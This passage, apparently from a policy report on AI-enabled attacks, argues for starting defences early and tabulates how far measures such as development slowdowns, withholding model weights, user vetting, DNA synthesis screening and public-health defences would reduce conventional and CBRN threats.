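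This risk of delay is a reason to start on defences immediately. It supports a slowdown only where a defence is under way and would otherwise be ready too late. Screening hardly meets that condition, because what it still needs is mainly a law.

The table rates each option by how much it would reduce the threat if governments or companies carried it out competently. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. "Slowdown" means leading developers improve their models more gradually, and "halt" means every developer stops training stronger ones. The final column rates how much each option's success depends on other countries.

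| Measure | Models already public | Future models | Conventional attacks | CBRN attacks | Dependence on foreign cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | None | Some, by delaying them | Little | Some, if stronger models would help attackers more | High |
| Halt | None | Much, while it lasts | Little | Some to much, while it lasts | Very high |
| Pause on one line of research | None | Some | Little | Some | High |
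| Filtering training data | None | Some | Little | Some, mainly biological | High |
| Withholding weights | None | Some, until a rival publishes | Little | Some | High |
| Vetting users | Some, but not for downloaded copies | Some | Little | Some | High |
| Monitoring accounts | Some, but not for downloaded copies | Some | Some | Some | Medium |
| Securing weights against theft | None | Some | Little | Some | Medium |
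| Synthesis screening | Much | Much | None | Much for viruses made from ordered DNA, none for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | Medium |
| Public-health defences | Much | Much | Little | Much for contagious diseases, little for most other weapons | Low to medium |
| Infrastructure and physical protection | Some | Some | Some to much | Little | Low |
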